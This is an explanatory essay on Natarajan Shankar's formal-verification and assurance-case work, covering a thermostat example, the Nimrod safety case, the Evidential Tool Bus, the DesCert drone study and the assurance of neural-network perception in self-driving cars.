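# Natarajan Shankar on how far formal verification can support AI safety claims

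## What does a formal proof about a physical system establish, and what does it assume?

Natarajan Shankar is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. He works on formal verification, which means proving by mathematical logic, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. His 1986 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, later a book, contains a machine-checked proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem (roughly, that no consistent list of axioms a computer could generate will settle every question of arithmetic). He joined SRI in 1989 and helped create the Prototype Verification System (PVS), in which people write specifications and proofs for a computer to check. He and his colleagues Sam Owre and John Rushby won the 2012 CAV Award, a prize in computer-aided verification, for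 PVS. SRI announced that the Association for Computing Machinery had made him a Fellow in its 2025 class.

Some researchers now propose to prove that AI systems are safe. Shankar's work is relevant because he has spent years on the step from a theorem about a model to a claim about a physical machine. The record of his views is patchy, consisting mostly of terse slides and reports with many authors. The two most important items here are a slide deck by Shankar (2014), *Assurance-Driven Design of Cyber-Physical Systems*, and a long report by Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), *DesCert*, from a software-certification project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The report has eleven authors and doesn't show which of them held which views, but one can fairly attribute a claim to Shankar if it also appears in a deck under his name alone.

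### Specification, model and proof

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. A model is a mathematical description of the system. For software, it describes how each instruction changes the computer's memory. For a room or a car, it uses equations or inequalities to limit how temperature or speed can change. A proof is a chain of logical steps that derives the specification from the model.

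Testing checks the sorting program on some lists, while a proof covers every list, including those nobody would think to try. But the proof applies only to the model, and it establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. If the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct. This difference between what the specification requires and what people want is usually called a specification gap.

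Shankar's colleague Rushby, on SRI's *assurance cases* page, describes formal verification as establishing that one formal model, typically of an implementation, is consistent with another, typically of a specification. SRI's *Formal Methods Program* (2025) includes a much broader definition from a DARPA guide, which refers to machine-checked evidence that systems will act as intended. Rushby's definition is the accurate one, because a proof can relate one written description to another but cannot show that either matches the physical machine or what anyone intended.

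Shankar is more optimistic about software than this might suggest. In their talk slides *Software Assurance*, Shankar and Devesh Bhatt, a Honeywell researcher, write that engineers can in principle build software to perfection, "modulo messy reality", though the accurate specifications this requires are "a tough challenge". The Software Certification Consortium's *SCC Meeting 21 Program Agenda* (2023) lists a talk by Shankar with nearly the same title. Shankar's own slides, *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, replace "a tough challenge" with "easier said than done". Both sets of slides describe formal modelling and analysis as practical and even necessary, "but not a panacea".

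Several results support the optimism. The milestones in the two decks include CompCert (2008), a compiler for a subset of the C language proven to produce code that behaves as the source program does; seL4 (2010), the core of an operating system; and the verification of Intel's i7 processor (2009). These are all digital systems. Engineers make a processor fit its model by designing it to follow a logical description and rejecting the chips that don't. That fit can still fail. The decks also list Row Hammer, an attack in which repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. Most software proofs assume that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it.

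Shankar has a scheme for laying out what a safety claim depends on when the system includes things like a room, a road or the weather, which are not made to match a set of axioms.

### The eight-variables model

In a cyber-physical system, computers use sensors and actuators to control physical equipment, which engineers call the plant. Engine controllers, robots and power grids are examples. Shankar describes such a system with eight variables. Four (monitored, input, output and controlled) come from an older scheme by the software engineer David Parnas, and the other four add the plant, its surroundings and the human operator. Each "variable" is a whole history of values over time, not a variable in a program. The right-hand column of the table follows Shankar's running example, a thermostat that heats a room.

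| Variable | What it covers | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (e) | Outside conditions that act on the plant | Heat leaking out of the room |
| Pose (p) | The physical state of the plant | The temperature of the room |
| Monitored (m) | The physical quantity at the sensor | The temperature where the thermometer hangs |
| Input (i) | The digital value the sensor produces | The temperature reading |
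| Command (k) | The operator's instructions | On/off switch and set temperature |
| Output (o) | The digital signal to the actuator | "Heater on" or "heater off" |
| Controlled (c) | The actuator's physical effect on the plant | Heat from the heater |
| Display (d) | The information the operator gets | The reading on the panel |

The safety claim is then a single if–then statement. With the letters from the table, it runs:

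```
IF    environment assumption   (e)
and   plant model              (e, c, p, m)
and   sensor accuracy          (m, i)
and   actuator response        (o, c)
and   controller behaviour     (i, k, o, d)
and   operator model           (d, k)
THEN  requirement              (k, e, p, d)
```

The environment assumption limits how fast heat leaks out of the room. The plant model relates that leakage and the heater's warmth to the temperatures in the room and at the thermometer. Sensor accuracy bounds the difference between the true temperature at the thermometer and the reading, and actuator response ties the "on" signal to actual heat. Controller behaviour, the software's part, determines the signal and display for given readings and commands. The operator model restricts what the person does. Shankar and colleagues mention a console interlock that blocks certain commands in certain modes. The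 requirement contains none of Parnas's four variables. It concerns only what someone outside the control loop could observe, as it should, because the occupants care about the room's temperature rather than the reading.

Once all six premises are in mathematical form, a person can prove the if–then statement in a system like PVS. Engineers can also prove the controller premise separately, by showing that the code does what its specification demands. A component that learned its behaviour from data has no such written specification to start from. The other five premises are claims about air, metal and people. Logic cannot show that a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, so someone has to test thermometers. In a diagram in *Software Assurance*, Shankar and Bhatt colour the verified parts gold and the assumptions and models, which need empirical evidence, green. Engineers combine both kinds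 of support in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets its claims in a given environment.

Most of the trouble arises because an if–then statement stays true when one of its premises is false, but then provides no information about the conclusion.

### The thermostat, working and failing

Suppose a room must stay above 18°C. The numbers that follow are illustrative, but the argument has the same shape as the one in *DesCert*. The premises are:

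- The thermometer errs by at most 0.5°C.
- The thermostat switches the heater on when the reading falls to 19°C.
- Heat reaches the room within 3 minutes of that moment.
- Until then the room cools by no more than 0.1°C a minute.
- Once the heat arrives, the room warms by at least 0.05°C a minute.

In the worst case the thermometer reads half a degree too high, so the room is really at 18.5°C when the reading reaches 19°C. Over the next three minutes it can lose another 0.3 degrees. That leaves 18.2°C, and from there the temperature rises. In general, let Δ be the margin between the switch-on reading and the limit, ε the sensor error, ρ the fastest cooling rate and τ the delay. The room stays above the limit as long as

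Δ − ε > ρτ

which here is 1 − 0.5 > 0.1 × 3. (The corresponding inequality in *DesCert* has its sign the wrong way round and the temperature limit left in. The prose around it makes the intention clear, but nobody could have got a proof from the printed version past a proof checker.)

Shankar and colleagues write that stating requirements even for a simple system "can be quite subtle", and their thermostat example seems to bear this out. If the room is at 15°C when someone turns the thermostat on, no controller can keep it "always above 18°C". The temperature may fall to 14.7°C before any heat arrives and then take up to 66 minutes to reach 18°C, so the specification has to become something like "above 18°C from 69 minutes after switch-on". If it also sets an upper limit, a room that starts too hot violates it immediately, and the system has no way to cool the room. The heater also should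 not switch on and off all day, so the switch-on and switch-off readings must differ by more than twice the sensor error. Otherwise, sensor error alone could toggle the heater when the room's temperature had not changed.

Suppose someone opens a window in January and the room starts to lose 0.5°C a minute. In three minutes it drops from 18.5°C to 17°C, and it keeps dropping if the heater cannot make up the loss. The thermometer is accurate and the software meets its specification. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply here because it covers only rooms that lose at most 0.1°C a minute. *DesCert* requires models that approximate the real behaviour of the physical parts closely enough. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a paper on cyber-physical systems, states that nobody should trust a guarantee whose assumptions have failed. It lists assumptions that engineers may need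 to make about sensor coverage, calibration, noise, the handling of outliers, traction and the limits of actuators.

A designer can assume less. If the room can lose 0.5°C a minute and the delay stays the same, the thermostat must switch on at a reading above 20°C, and the heater must be powerful enough to warm a room with an open window. These changes cost money and use more fuel, and the system would still fail if a door were missing. In general, a weaker assumption is more likely to hold, but the same conclusion then requires a more capable system, and an assumption weak enough to be certain is usually too weak to prove much from.

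A system can also fail its users when every premise of its proof is true. In the 2014 slides, Shankar gives the thermostat's goal as keeping the *average* temperature across the room above the set value. Suppose nine tenths of the air is at 20.5°C and the rest, in a corner with a water pipe, is at 0°C. The average is 18.45°C, so the system meets its requirement while the pipe freezes. (This example is inferred from Shankar's wording and is not his own.) This specification gap is harder to notice than the open window, where anyone who logs the cooling rate can discover that the leakage assumption is false. Here the premises and the conclusion are true, and a log of the average temperature would show nothing wrong.

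The requirement could instead be that the coldest point in the room stay above 18°C. But the system has only one thermometer, so the proof would need a model of how air circulates to relate its reading to the coldest point. A requirement closer to what people want tends to need a more detailed plant model, which someone must then check against the physical system. Shankar's documents give different requirements for this toy system. The later decks and *DesCert* replace the average with a requirement that the room temperature stay between a minimum and a maximum, without specifying where in the room. None of these requirements is a mistake, but each leaves something out, and only a person who knows what the room is for can judge whether the omission matters. Both later decks attribute many major software flaws to poor requirements.

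### Three layers, each with its own assumptions

The argument above assumed a three-minute delay. Most of that is the heater warming up, but some is computing time, and someone has to show that the computing is as fast as the argument assumes. In the 2014 slides, which he wrote while applying the method to a robot called the Landshark, Shankar divides the work into three layers. Each layer must satisfy the assumptions of the layer above it.

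The top layer, the mathematical model, contains the physics, the environment assumptions, the requirement, and a mathematical description of the controller. Below it, the engineering model describes the algorithms and architecture: which programs run, how often they run, how they exchange messages, and how the physical parts can fail. At the bottom, the computation model treats the programs as processes on a real machine, where software called a hypervisor keeps them from interfering with one another by dividing the computer into isolated compartments.

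Message delay shows how the layers connect. In the slides, the thermometer and the thermostat are separate programs. Each wakes every 49 to 51 milliseconds by its own clock, and a message between them takes at most 1 millisecond. Because the clocks drift, the thermostat may not wake just after a reading arrives. A reading that arrives just after the thermostat has checked its mailbox waits a full period. The longest possible time from sending to processing is therefore 1 + 51 = 52 milliseconds. Shankar's slide states this theorem only in words, as a bound by "the maximum transmission latency and the maximum receiver period", but by this reasoning "and" must mean "plus".

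*DesCert* contains a similar theorem with the sum written out, but it uses the *sender's* period. That formula bounds how old the newest reading in the mailbox can be when the thermostat checks it. If the thermometer sends a reading now, it sends the next within 51 milliseconds, and that one arrives within 52, so the newest reading available is never older than 52 milliseconds. This bound matches the one on the time between sending a reading and processing it only because both programs have the same period. If the thermometer slowed to one reading a second, a reading would still be processed within 52 milliseconds of being sent, but the thermostat might be acting on one that was 1,001 milliseconds old.

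Larrieu and Shankar (2014), in *A Framework for High-Assurance Quasi-Synchronous Systems*, proved bounds of this kind, checked the proofs in PVS and applied the bounds to a thermostat. Related theorems in *DesCert* cover lost messages and dead components. With the slides' numbers, a mailbox that holds one message can lose a reading but never two in a row, and a mailbox that holds two messages loses none. If the thermostat gets no new reading for two of its periods, the software can safely treat the thermometer as broken.

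For a room these delays are trivial, since at 0.1°C a minute the temperature changes by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree in 52 milliseconds. They matter more in the other example in *Software Assurance*, a vehicle that must hold its speed while the slope of the road changes. A car at 30 metres a second travels about a metre and a half in 52 milliseconds.

The engineering layer derives the figure of 52 milliseconds, which the mathematical layer then assumes. That figure depends on the 1 and the 51, which the computation layer has to justify by showing that the processes run at the stated rate, finish their work in the 2 milliseconds the slides allow, and receive their messages intact and on time. If another program takes up so much processor time that the thermostat runs only every 80 milliseconds, the theorem in PVS still holds but the bound is wrong, as with the open window. At the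 lowest level, *DesCert* has a premise about the physical platform that the proof assumes.

Timing assumptions are easier to check than assumptions about the weather because a computer can monitor its own clock. Radler, the tool Shankar and colleagues use to define and build such architectures, adds code that checks the latency bounds while the system runs and flags any message based on stale or missing inputs. The system can detect an open window only if someone has thought of windows in advance and fitted a sensor to each one, and each sensor requires its own assumption about accuracy.

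## How does Shankar combine proofs, tests and judgement in one argument?

Before selling the thermostat, a manufacturer would need tests and judgement as well as a proof of its if–then statement. An assurance case arranges all of these as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, such as "the room stays above 18°C". The next level contains subclaims that would together make the claim true (for the thermostat, the six premises of the eight-variables model). Each subclaim divides again until every branch ends in evidence, or in an assumption that evidence supports.

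Shankar and colleagues allow three kinds of step in such a tree. A deductive step breaks a claim into subclaims that logically imply it, so proofs belong here. An inductive step supports a claim with tests. If a laboratory tests 200 thermometers and all are accurate to half a degree, the next one probably is too, though this isn't logically guaranteed. A probabilistic step calculates a chance of failure. *Assurance for Complex Systems*, a 2009 talk by Rushby and Shankar, gives an example with a monitor, a simpler component that watches the main system for violations of safety requirements. If the main system works 999 times in 1,000, and there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is flawless, the combination should fail about once in a million times. Multiplying the two 1 in 1,000 chances relies on an argument by Littlewood and Rushby that failures of the main system and flaws in the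 monitor are independent.

Every branch of the argument depends on judgement, although judgement is not a separate step. Someone decides that 200 thermometers are enough and that a cooling rate of 0.1°C a minute covers the houses where people will install the device. Nobody can count how often a monitor is flawless, so that figure is largely a judgement too. When Rushby and Shankar ask how anyone knows that such a case is sound, their first answer is "a lot of expert judgement". They add that the main argument ought to follow from listed assumptions, models of the design and standard laws of reasoning. If it does, the judgements are mostly at the ends of the branches and in the choice of the top claim, where a reviewer can find them.

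The talk contrasts this with certification by standards, which usually prescribe the evidence but leave the claims and the argument unstated. Aviation guidance, for example, requires tests in which each condition in the code affects a decision on its own. Rushby and Shankar ask whether passing shows good testing or good requirements. They also describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, with certain tanks critically low on fuel. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the "healthiest" was supposed to send its data to the rest of the aircraft. The one chosen could not send any data, and the backup systems stayed off because the computers had not both failed. Rushby and Shankar suggest that the standards may have worked in the past because of unwritten factors such as caution and a safety culture, which outsourcing and complacency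 are eroding.

### The Nimrod fire

An argument can be written down and still be bad. Shankar's usual example is an aircraft that had a written safety case, which is an assurance case whose top claim is that the system is safe.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, 90 seconds after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people aboard died. In the account by Shankar and Bhatt, leaking fuel touched a duct that carried air at 470°C and had frayed or inadequate insulation. The danger had built up in stages. The hot ducts dated from 1969–75 and 1979–84, and the manufacturer, BAE, added air-to-air refuelling in 1982 and upgraded it in 1989. BAE then wrote the safety case in consultation with the defence company QinetiQ. (Shankar and Bhatt date this to 2001–2004, while the head of the official inquiry has put it at 2004–05.)

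That inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Shankar and Bhatt quote its verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the case left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base did not help write it, and the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

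Anyone who looked could have seen these flaws, such as a hot duct beside a fuel tank or a list of risks with two-fifths unresolved. Haddon-Cave complains that people who write safety cases try to show that a machine is safe when they should ask why it might not be, and that auditors check the process but ignore the substance. He also cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warns that the skill of challenging a case is too often missing. If nobody tries to refute an argument, the fact that it hasn't been refuted is no evidence for it, because a bad argument would also have gone unrefuted.

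Haddon-Cave mainly wants safety cases to be shorter, written in-house with the help of crews and maintainers, and renamed "Risk Cases". Shankar wants to change the argument itself. He and his DesCert colleagues write that a case covering every source of failure in full, from poor regulation to bad maintenance, would be too complex for any evaluator to find its flaws. For the Nimrod, they would start from the simple claim that fuel and ignition never meet outside the combustion chamber. To support it, engineers must keep hot parts physically and thermally isolated from fuel, and an inspector can easily detect any departure from that. Nobody could honestly have made this argument for the Nimrod as it stood, and trying and failing to make it would have been a warning.

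### Arguments that are easy to break

Shankar calls an argument efficient if a sceptical reviewer can easily find any flaws by examining the steps one at a time, without testing the whole system. His slogan is "fail-big, fail-easy". This kind of efficiency helps the reviewer, though the author may have to work harder.

He also wants a large "falsification space". He gives no formal definition, but he seems to mean the range of situations in which a claim could turn out to be false. Suppose a programmer wants to argue that a program cannot crash by confusing one kind of data with another. If the argument relies on inspecting every line, only someone who studies that particular program could refute it. The programmer could instead use a language with a typechecker, a tool that rejects any program containing such confusions. The argument then depends on the claim that the typechecker never accepts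 such a program, and a single failure in anybody's project would refute that claim. Every user of the language is in effect testing it. If years of use reveal no failure, the claim deserves more trust than one reviewer's inspection, and many projects can share the work of establishing it.

Shankar and Bhatt list five ingredients of an efficient argument: precise claims, models and assumptions that someone can validate, reusable tools, architectural separation, and a rigorous chain of reasoning and evidence. An error in *DesCert* shows why precision is useful. Its formula for the distance between a drone and another point subtracts the squares of the coordinates when it should square their differences. For the points (0, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0), this gives the square root of −25. It is probably a typing error, but the formula is precise enough for any reader to refute quickly, unlike a vague claim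 such as "the drone is near its destination". Architectural separation means that components affect one another only in ways the designers intended. Rushby and Shankar explicitly rule out unmodelled interaction through the physical equipment, which is how the Nimrod's fuel system and hot duct interacted.

The list of what makes arguments inefficient is mostly the reverse: imprecise claims, unfalsifiable assumptions, flawed or irrelevant evidence, and invalid reasoning. It also includes complicated technical arguments and poor tracking of changes. Tracking changes matters for the Nimrod because an argument about fuel and heat needs checking again whenever someone adds a pipe.

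Big claims are more likely to be false than small ones, and when one fails it undermines every system that depends on it. Shankar would reply that this exposure is the aim. But somebody has to do the expensive work of establishing the big claim, and the DesCert team had made little progress on this by 2022. Shankar and colleagues admit that they "did not take a serious stab" at qualifying their tools, the formal process of showing that a tool can be trusted, because it would have been extremely costly. Only one tool in the suite had been qualified.

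### The Evidential Tool Bus

Keeping track of change is hard when the evidence comes from many programs. *HACMS Ground Team Integration* (Rushby, 2012) describes a project in which SRI had to combine code from several groups, along with the formal assurances supplied for it, on the Landshark robot and a Cadillac. SRI's technology for combining the assurances was the Evidential Tool Bus, which runs other tools and records which claims their results support. Shankar co-authored the paper that presents it, *Tool Integration with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Cruanes, Hamon and colleagues, 2013).

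The tool bus's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A Datalog rule has a conclusion and conditions that imply it. For example, x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of some z and z is an ancestor of y. The tool bus also allows conditions that only another program can settle. When it reaches one, it runs that program and uses the answer.

Shankar's worked example in his 2014 slides is DO-178C, the guidance for certifying aviation software. Simplified and put into near-English, the rules are:

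```
compliant(S)      if  A2_check(S) and A3_check(S) and A4_check(S)
                  and A5_check(S) and A6_check(S) and A7_check(S)

A4_check(S)       if  A4_verify(S, E)
                  and the reports in E give the required answers

A4_verify(S, E)   if  S contains requirements, a design and a checklist
                  and someone has reviewed the checklist
                  and the tools for the checklist items produce E
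```

S is the full set of assurance documents, and A2 to A7 are groups of objectives in the guidance. To verify A4, which covers the software design, the tool bus first collects the high-level requirements (what the software must do), the low-level requirements (what each module must do), the architecture and the checklist. It looks for a review of the checklist, a point where human judgement enters. It then generates a new rule that calls tools for the checklist items, such as whether the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones and whether they conform to the design standards. The tool bus packages the reports as E, and in a separate certification phase it opens the package and checks the answers. If all six groups pass, the top claim follows, and the tree of rules that produced it is the argument.

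The tool bus uses the version-control system Git to identify files, so a claim about last month's requirements does not silently carry over to this month's. When an input changes, the tool bus can update the evidence that depended on that input. The second version, which SRI built with the German research institute fortiss, also has a logic of attestations for recording who vouches for a claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) applies the tool bus to automated valet parking. A run there ends either with a complete assurance case or with a pointer to the step that failed.

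Outsiders describe the tool bus more narrowly than its name might suggest. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) classes it as primarily a system for obtaining, maintaining and managing evidence, and notes that the original version was last changed in 2016. *Resolute* (2014), about a similar language, points out that the tool bus has no built-in connection to a model of the system's architecture, so whoever writes the rules has to supply one.

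### What the DesCert project applied it to

SRI worked with Honeywell and the University of Washington on DesCert. The first case study was a fail-safe module for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. The module takes over when the battery runs low, when the drone loses GPS or contact with the ground, or when it leaves its permitted area.

Shankar and colleagues made their most useful discovery before any proof, while writing the requirements in CLEAR, a restricted form of English with exact meanings. Under the original plan, the drone would fly back to its launch site when the battery was low. Flying back requires GPS, but the plan treated GPS loss as a separate problem with a lower priority. The team added a rule that the drone must land immediately if the battery is low and GPS is missing. They also found that the plan lacked detail about what to do when several failures coincide.

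They then verified four properties with a model checker, a program that either proves a property of every reachable state of a model or produces a counterexample. One property was that the drone is never in its "normal" state when the battery is below a threshold. The flawed plan would have passed this check because flying back to the launch site is not the normal state, so the property holds with or without GPS. Another tool reported that the battery requirements did not cover the case where GPS is available and the battery is just above the threshold. The team judged this harmless because other requirements cover normal flight. A test generator achieved 64.6% coverage of the battery requirements, and the team had not yet analysed the source code systematically.

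The project later moved to larger systems. In the abstract for Varadarajan's 2024 talk, *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs*, Bhatt, Ren and colleagues report applying their work to an industrial-scale defence avionics platform. They had also built a prototype in which generative AI drafts requirements, engineers review each one, and tools look for conflicts and gaps. In *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction*, Shankar, Kim and colleagues (2024) used the tool bus for an aviation workflow that ran from generating evidence to constructing the assurance case. fortiss' *Case study Certibus* reports that the project brought 12 analysis tools and more than 50 evidence requirements into one model and tested the approach on a real drone. fortiss says this significantly reduced manual effort but gives no figure. In 2022 Shankar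 and colleagues were still waiting for enough data on certification costs to measure efficiency, so the economic case for efficient arguments is plausible but lacks numbers.

### Irrelevant evidence and missing hazards

The tool bus can establish that a report exists, that it concerns the current version of the software and that it contains a "Yes". But a person writes the rule that links the "Yes" to the claim, and the tool bus would apply even a bad rule. If someone wrote a rule that a fuel system is safe when the aircraft's paint has passed inspection, the tool bus would fetch the paint report and derive that the fuel system is safe. Even Shankar's DO-178C rule covers only six of the guidance's ten groups of objectives, omitting planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certifying authority. That is reasonable for a slide, but a tool bus using this rule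 would report software as compliant without checking those four groups.

The Nimrod safety case would have failed a rule requiring every listed risk to be closed, because 40% of them were still open. But the fatal risk would have passed the same rule if someone had marked it as closed and attached an irrelevant document.

Rushby and Shankar themselves raise the problem of overlooking hazards. They answer that a formal proof forces its author to list all the assumptions under which the system meets its requirement. A safety analyst can then ask what would happen if each assumption were false, and what could make it false. This would probably reveal the open window in the thermostat example. It would miss the frozen pipe, because every assumption in that case was true and the requirement was wrong.

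Later tools help a little. In the workflow Varadarajan presents, when a property fails, the software adds a "defeater" (a recorded reason to doubt a claim) to the assurance case. fortiss reports that automatic searches found attack paths nobody had considered. But these methods can only combine properties, threats and components that somebody has already put into the model.

Shankar's best reply is assurance-driven design, in which engineers build the argument along with the system and use it to guide their design choices. Shankar and colleagues argue that certifying a finished product invites confirmation bias, and that gaps found that late are usually too expensive to fix. Starting early also lets designers choose systems that require them to foresee fewer ways things could go wrong. If every hot duct is far from the fuel, the argument about the ducts doesn't need a complete list of the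 ways a coupling can leak or insulation can fray. Someone still has to anticipate fire, but that is much easier than anticipating every way it could start.

This is a good reason to begin early, but I doubt that doing so removes confirmation bias, because engineers who have spent years on a system and its argument have a strong motive to believe in both.

Rushby and Shankar's 2009 talk leaves the evaluation of a case to independent assessors. The Nimrod's safety case came from the aircraft's manufacturer, and very few of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft knew the case existed.

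## Can a system be assured when its learned components cannot be proved correct?

The thermostat and the drone ran software with written requirements. Nobody can write comparable requirements for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers instead train the network by adjusting its numerical weights until it labels a large set of example images correctly.

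In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2020), Jha, Rushby and Shankar take the position that nobody can assure such a network directly, and ask how the rest of a self-driving car could make up for that. Susmit Jha is a machine-learning researcher at SRI. The three authors call the paper "purely conceptual", and it has no mathematics or case study. Nothing shows which of its ideas came from Shankar rather than his coauthors.

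### Checking actions against a model of the world

Shankar and his coauthors divide an autonomous system into perception and action. Perception uses sensors to build a world model, which for a car is something like an annotated map showing the road layout, the signs, and the position, speed and likely intentions of everything nearby. Action uses that model to plan what the car does next. Both may involve machine learning.

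Planning a good path through traffic may need AI, but checking a path is easier. Conventional software can check whether any move other road users might make would cause a collision. Engineers can add a monitor that does this check, assure it by conventional methods, and let it override unsafe plans. But the monitor checks each plan against the world model, which learned components helped to build. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, the monitor will pass a plan that would hit her.

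The monitor could build its own model, but each way of doing so has drawbacks. Simple radar and conventional software are enough for emergency braking, and the paper endorses that as last-second protection, but it also warns that crude monitors can work against the car's plan. For example, if the car gives a cyclist a wide berth, a lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist. A fuller model built by conventional software would probably raise false alarms, and if it didn't, there would have been no reason to use machine learning. If the monitor has its own neural networks, those need assurance too, and they will probably have had less development and testing than the main system's. The paper therefore allows the monitor to use the car's own model, or a variant built from much the same sensors, and concentrates on making that model good.

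The model can be inexact as long as it is *safely approximate*, which means that any action shown to be safe in the model is also safe in the real world. The reverse need not hold. Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and the model places her somewhere between 25 and 35 metres. The monitor must then reject any plan that would be dangerous at any distance in that range, including some plans that would have been safe. This may delay the car a little, but it protects the pedestrian. If the model instead places her at exactly 40 metres, the guarantee no longer holds, because the monitor could approve a plan that is dangerous at 30.

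### Why the authors don't trust the network

Their main objection is that a neural network does very sophisticated curve fitting, a description they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Engineers fit the curve to the training images and hope the real world is smooth enough for it to work between those images. But safety-critical systems often fail in odd cases that differ sharply from neighbouring cases.

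Jha and colleagues cite as evidence adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give a completely different answer. They think these examples matter mainly because they show that a correctly classified image may have several misclassified ones only a few pixels away, whether or not anyone is attacking. Most research instead treats the examples as attacks to defend against. Jha and colleagues conclude that it is "reckless" to assume that good performance is robust, and that such systems will always fail more often than safety-critical use can tolerate.

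They find the usual remedies useful but insufficient. Software can check whether an image resembles the training data, but changing a few pixels can often defeat the check. Combining several networks in an ensemble usually improves accuracy, but nobody has good reason to think the networks will fail on different images. They have more hope for using different kinds of sensor, since fog or glare that defeats a camera may not affect radar.

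Even good sensors are of little use if the software combines their reports badly. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Jha and colleagues reproduce the accident investigators' timeline of how the software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar (laser ranging) |
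| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. So it never recognized that she was crossing the road, although the sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. The paper attributes this partly to the software switching between sensors, but every label in the list after the first entry comes from lidar. A second sensor might have helped, but keeping the record of steady movement across the road would have helped more.

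### Predicting what the sensors will report

In the authors' design, the world model predicts what each sensor should report next, and the sensor software returns the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, called the prediction error. This reverses the usual approach of working from an image back to the objects that caused it, which is hard because many different scenes can produce the same image. The authors call their approach predictive processing, after a theory of how the human brain perceives.

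A small prediction error confirms the model, which then needs only a slight adjustment. If the system isn't sure whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, it can keep both possibilities and check which better predicts the object's movement, since bicycles tend to travel with the traffic and pedestrians across it. In the Uber car, such a model would have kept track of the woman's movement from one moment to the next, however the system labeled her.

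A large error counts as a "surprise". A sensor may have failed, the model may be wrong, or something unexpected may have happened on the road. A second level of software, which uses rules and reasoning, then tries to find the cause. It can ignore a sensor for a while, change the model, or change the car's situation, for example by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles the cameras. It also tries to prevent surprises. If a truck hides part of the road, the software adds a "ghost", a car that might be there, to the model, and the car avoids any manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the ghost were real.

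In another example, the car is following a van on a freeway. As the car gets closer, the camera software detects a bicycle painted on the van's rear doors and relabels the van as a bicycle. The second level applies the rule that bicycles may not use freeways and concludes that the object is still a van.

### The assurance argument

Jha and colleagues only sketch the assurance case. Its parts rest on quite different kinds of support:

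| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The monitor rejects unsafe plans, given the model | Conventional assurance, which can include proof |
| Small prediction errors mean that the model is safely approximate | Tests in simulation |
| Hardware faults do not corrupt the model | An assumption about the fault-tolerant computer underneath |
| The model survives a brief misreading by a sensor | Assumptions that the world changes smoothly and that different sensors fail independently |
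| The model survives a lasting or widespread surprise | Second-level reasoning, with details left to each system |

Deduction connects these claims. Prediction errors are either small or large, so if the list of causes of large errors is complete and each claim is true, the car is safe. The paper suggests that engineers could make this argument fully deductive. Even then, it would be an if–then statement like the thermostat's, and its premises would be much harder to check than the accuracy of a thermometer.

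The authors identify the main danger to the claim about small errors. Suppose the perception software cannot detect red cars. The model then contains no red cars and predicts none, and the sensors report none, so the prediction error stays at zero until the vehicle hits a red car. The authors call such faults systemic and say that developers must remove them before release. A simulator can reveal them because it has the true list of objects. If it puts forty cars on a street and the perception software finds only the thirty-seven that aren't red, the fault is obvious. The authors think a few million simulated miles, with some rain and fog, could provide reasonable assurance.

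That works only if simulated red cars look to the network like real ones. It also works poorly for rare objects. If an object appears once in ten million miles, three million miles of representative driving will miss it about three times in four. The authors accept this and say that the simulation isn't meant to find rare cases. But if every sensor's software fails to detect a rare object, that object won't cause a surprise, so neither part of the argument covers it. They do call for testing whether surprises always occur when they should.

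The independence assumption is also weak. In a later report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that engineers have no feasible way to validate it and no strong reason to believe it. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and the software for every sensor may get them wrong together. Their example is a San Francisco accident in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi. They doubt that any test set would have included that. They do think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence, but much less than Jha and colleagues would need for the failure rates they have in mind.

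The paper also claims that second-level reasoning always makes the model more conservative and so can only make it safer. This is true of ghosts but not of the painted bicycle. Suppose the model is a set of possible situations and the monitor approves only actions that are safe in all of them. Adding a situation with a hidden car can only remove actions from the approved list, but ruling out situations in which the bicycle is real can add some. The paper mentions that some freeways allow bicycles. If the object really is a cyclist on the freeway, travelling at 6 metres a second, and the car is doing 30, a 48-metre gap that would be comfortable behind a van closes in two seconds.

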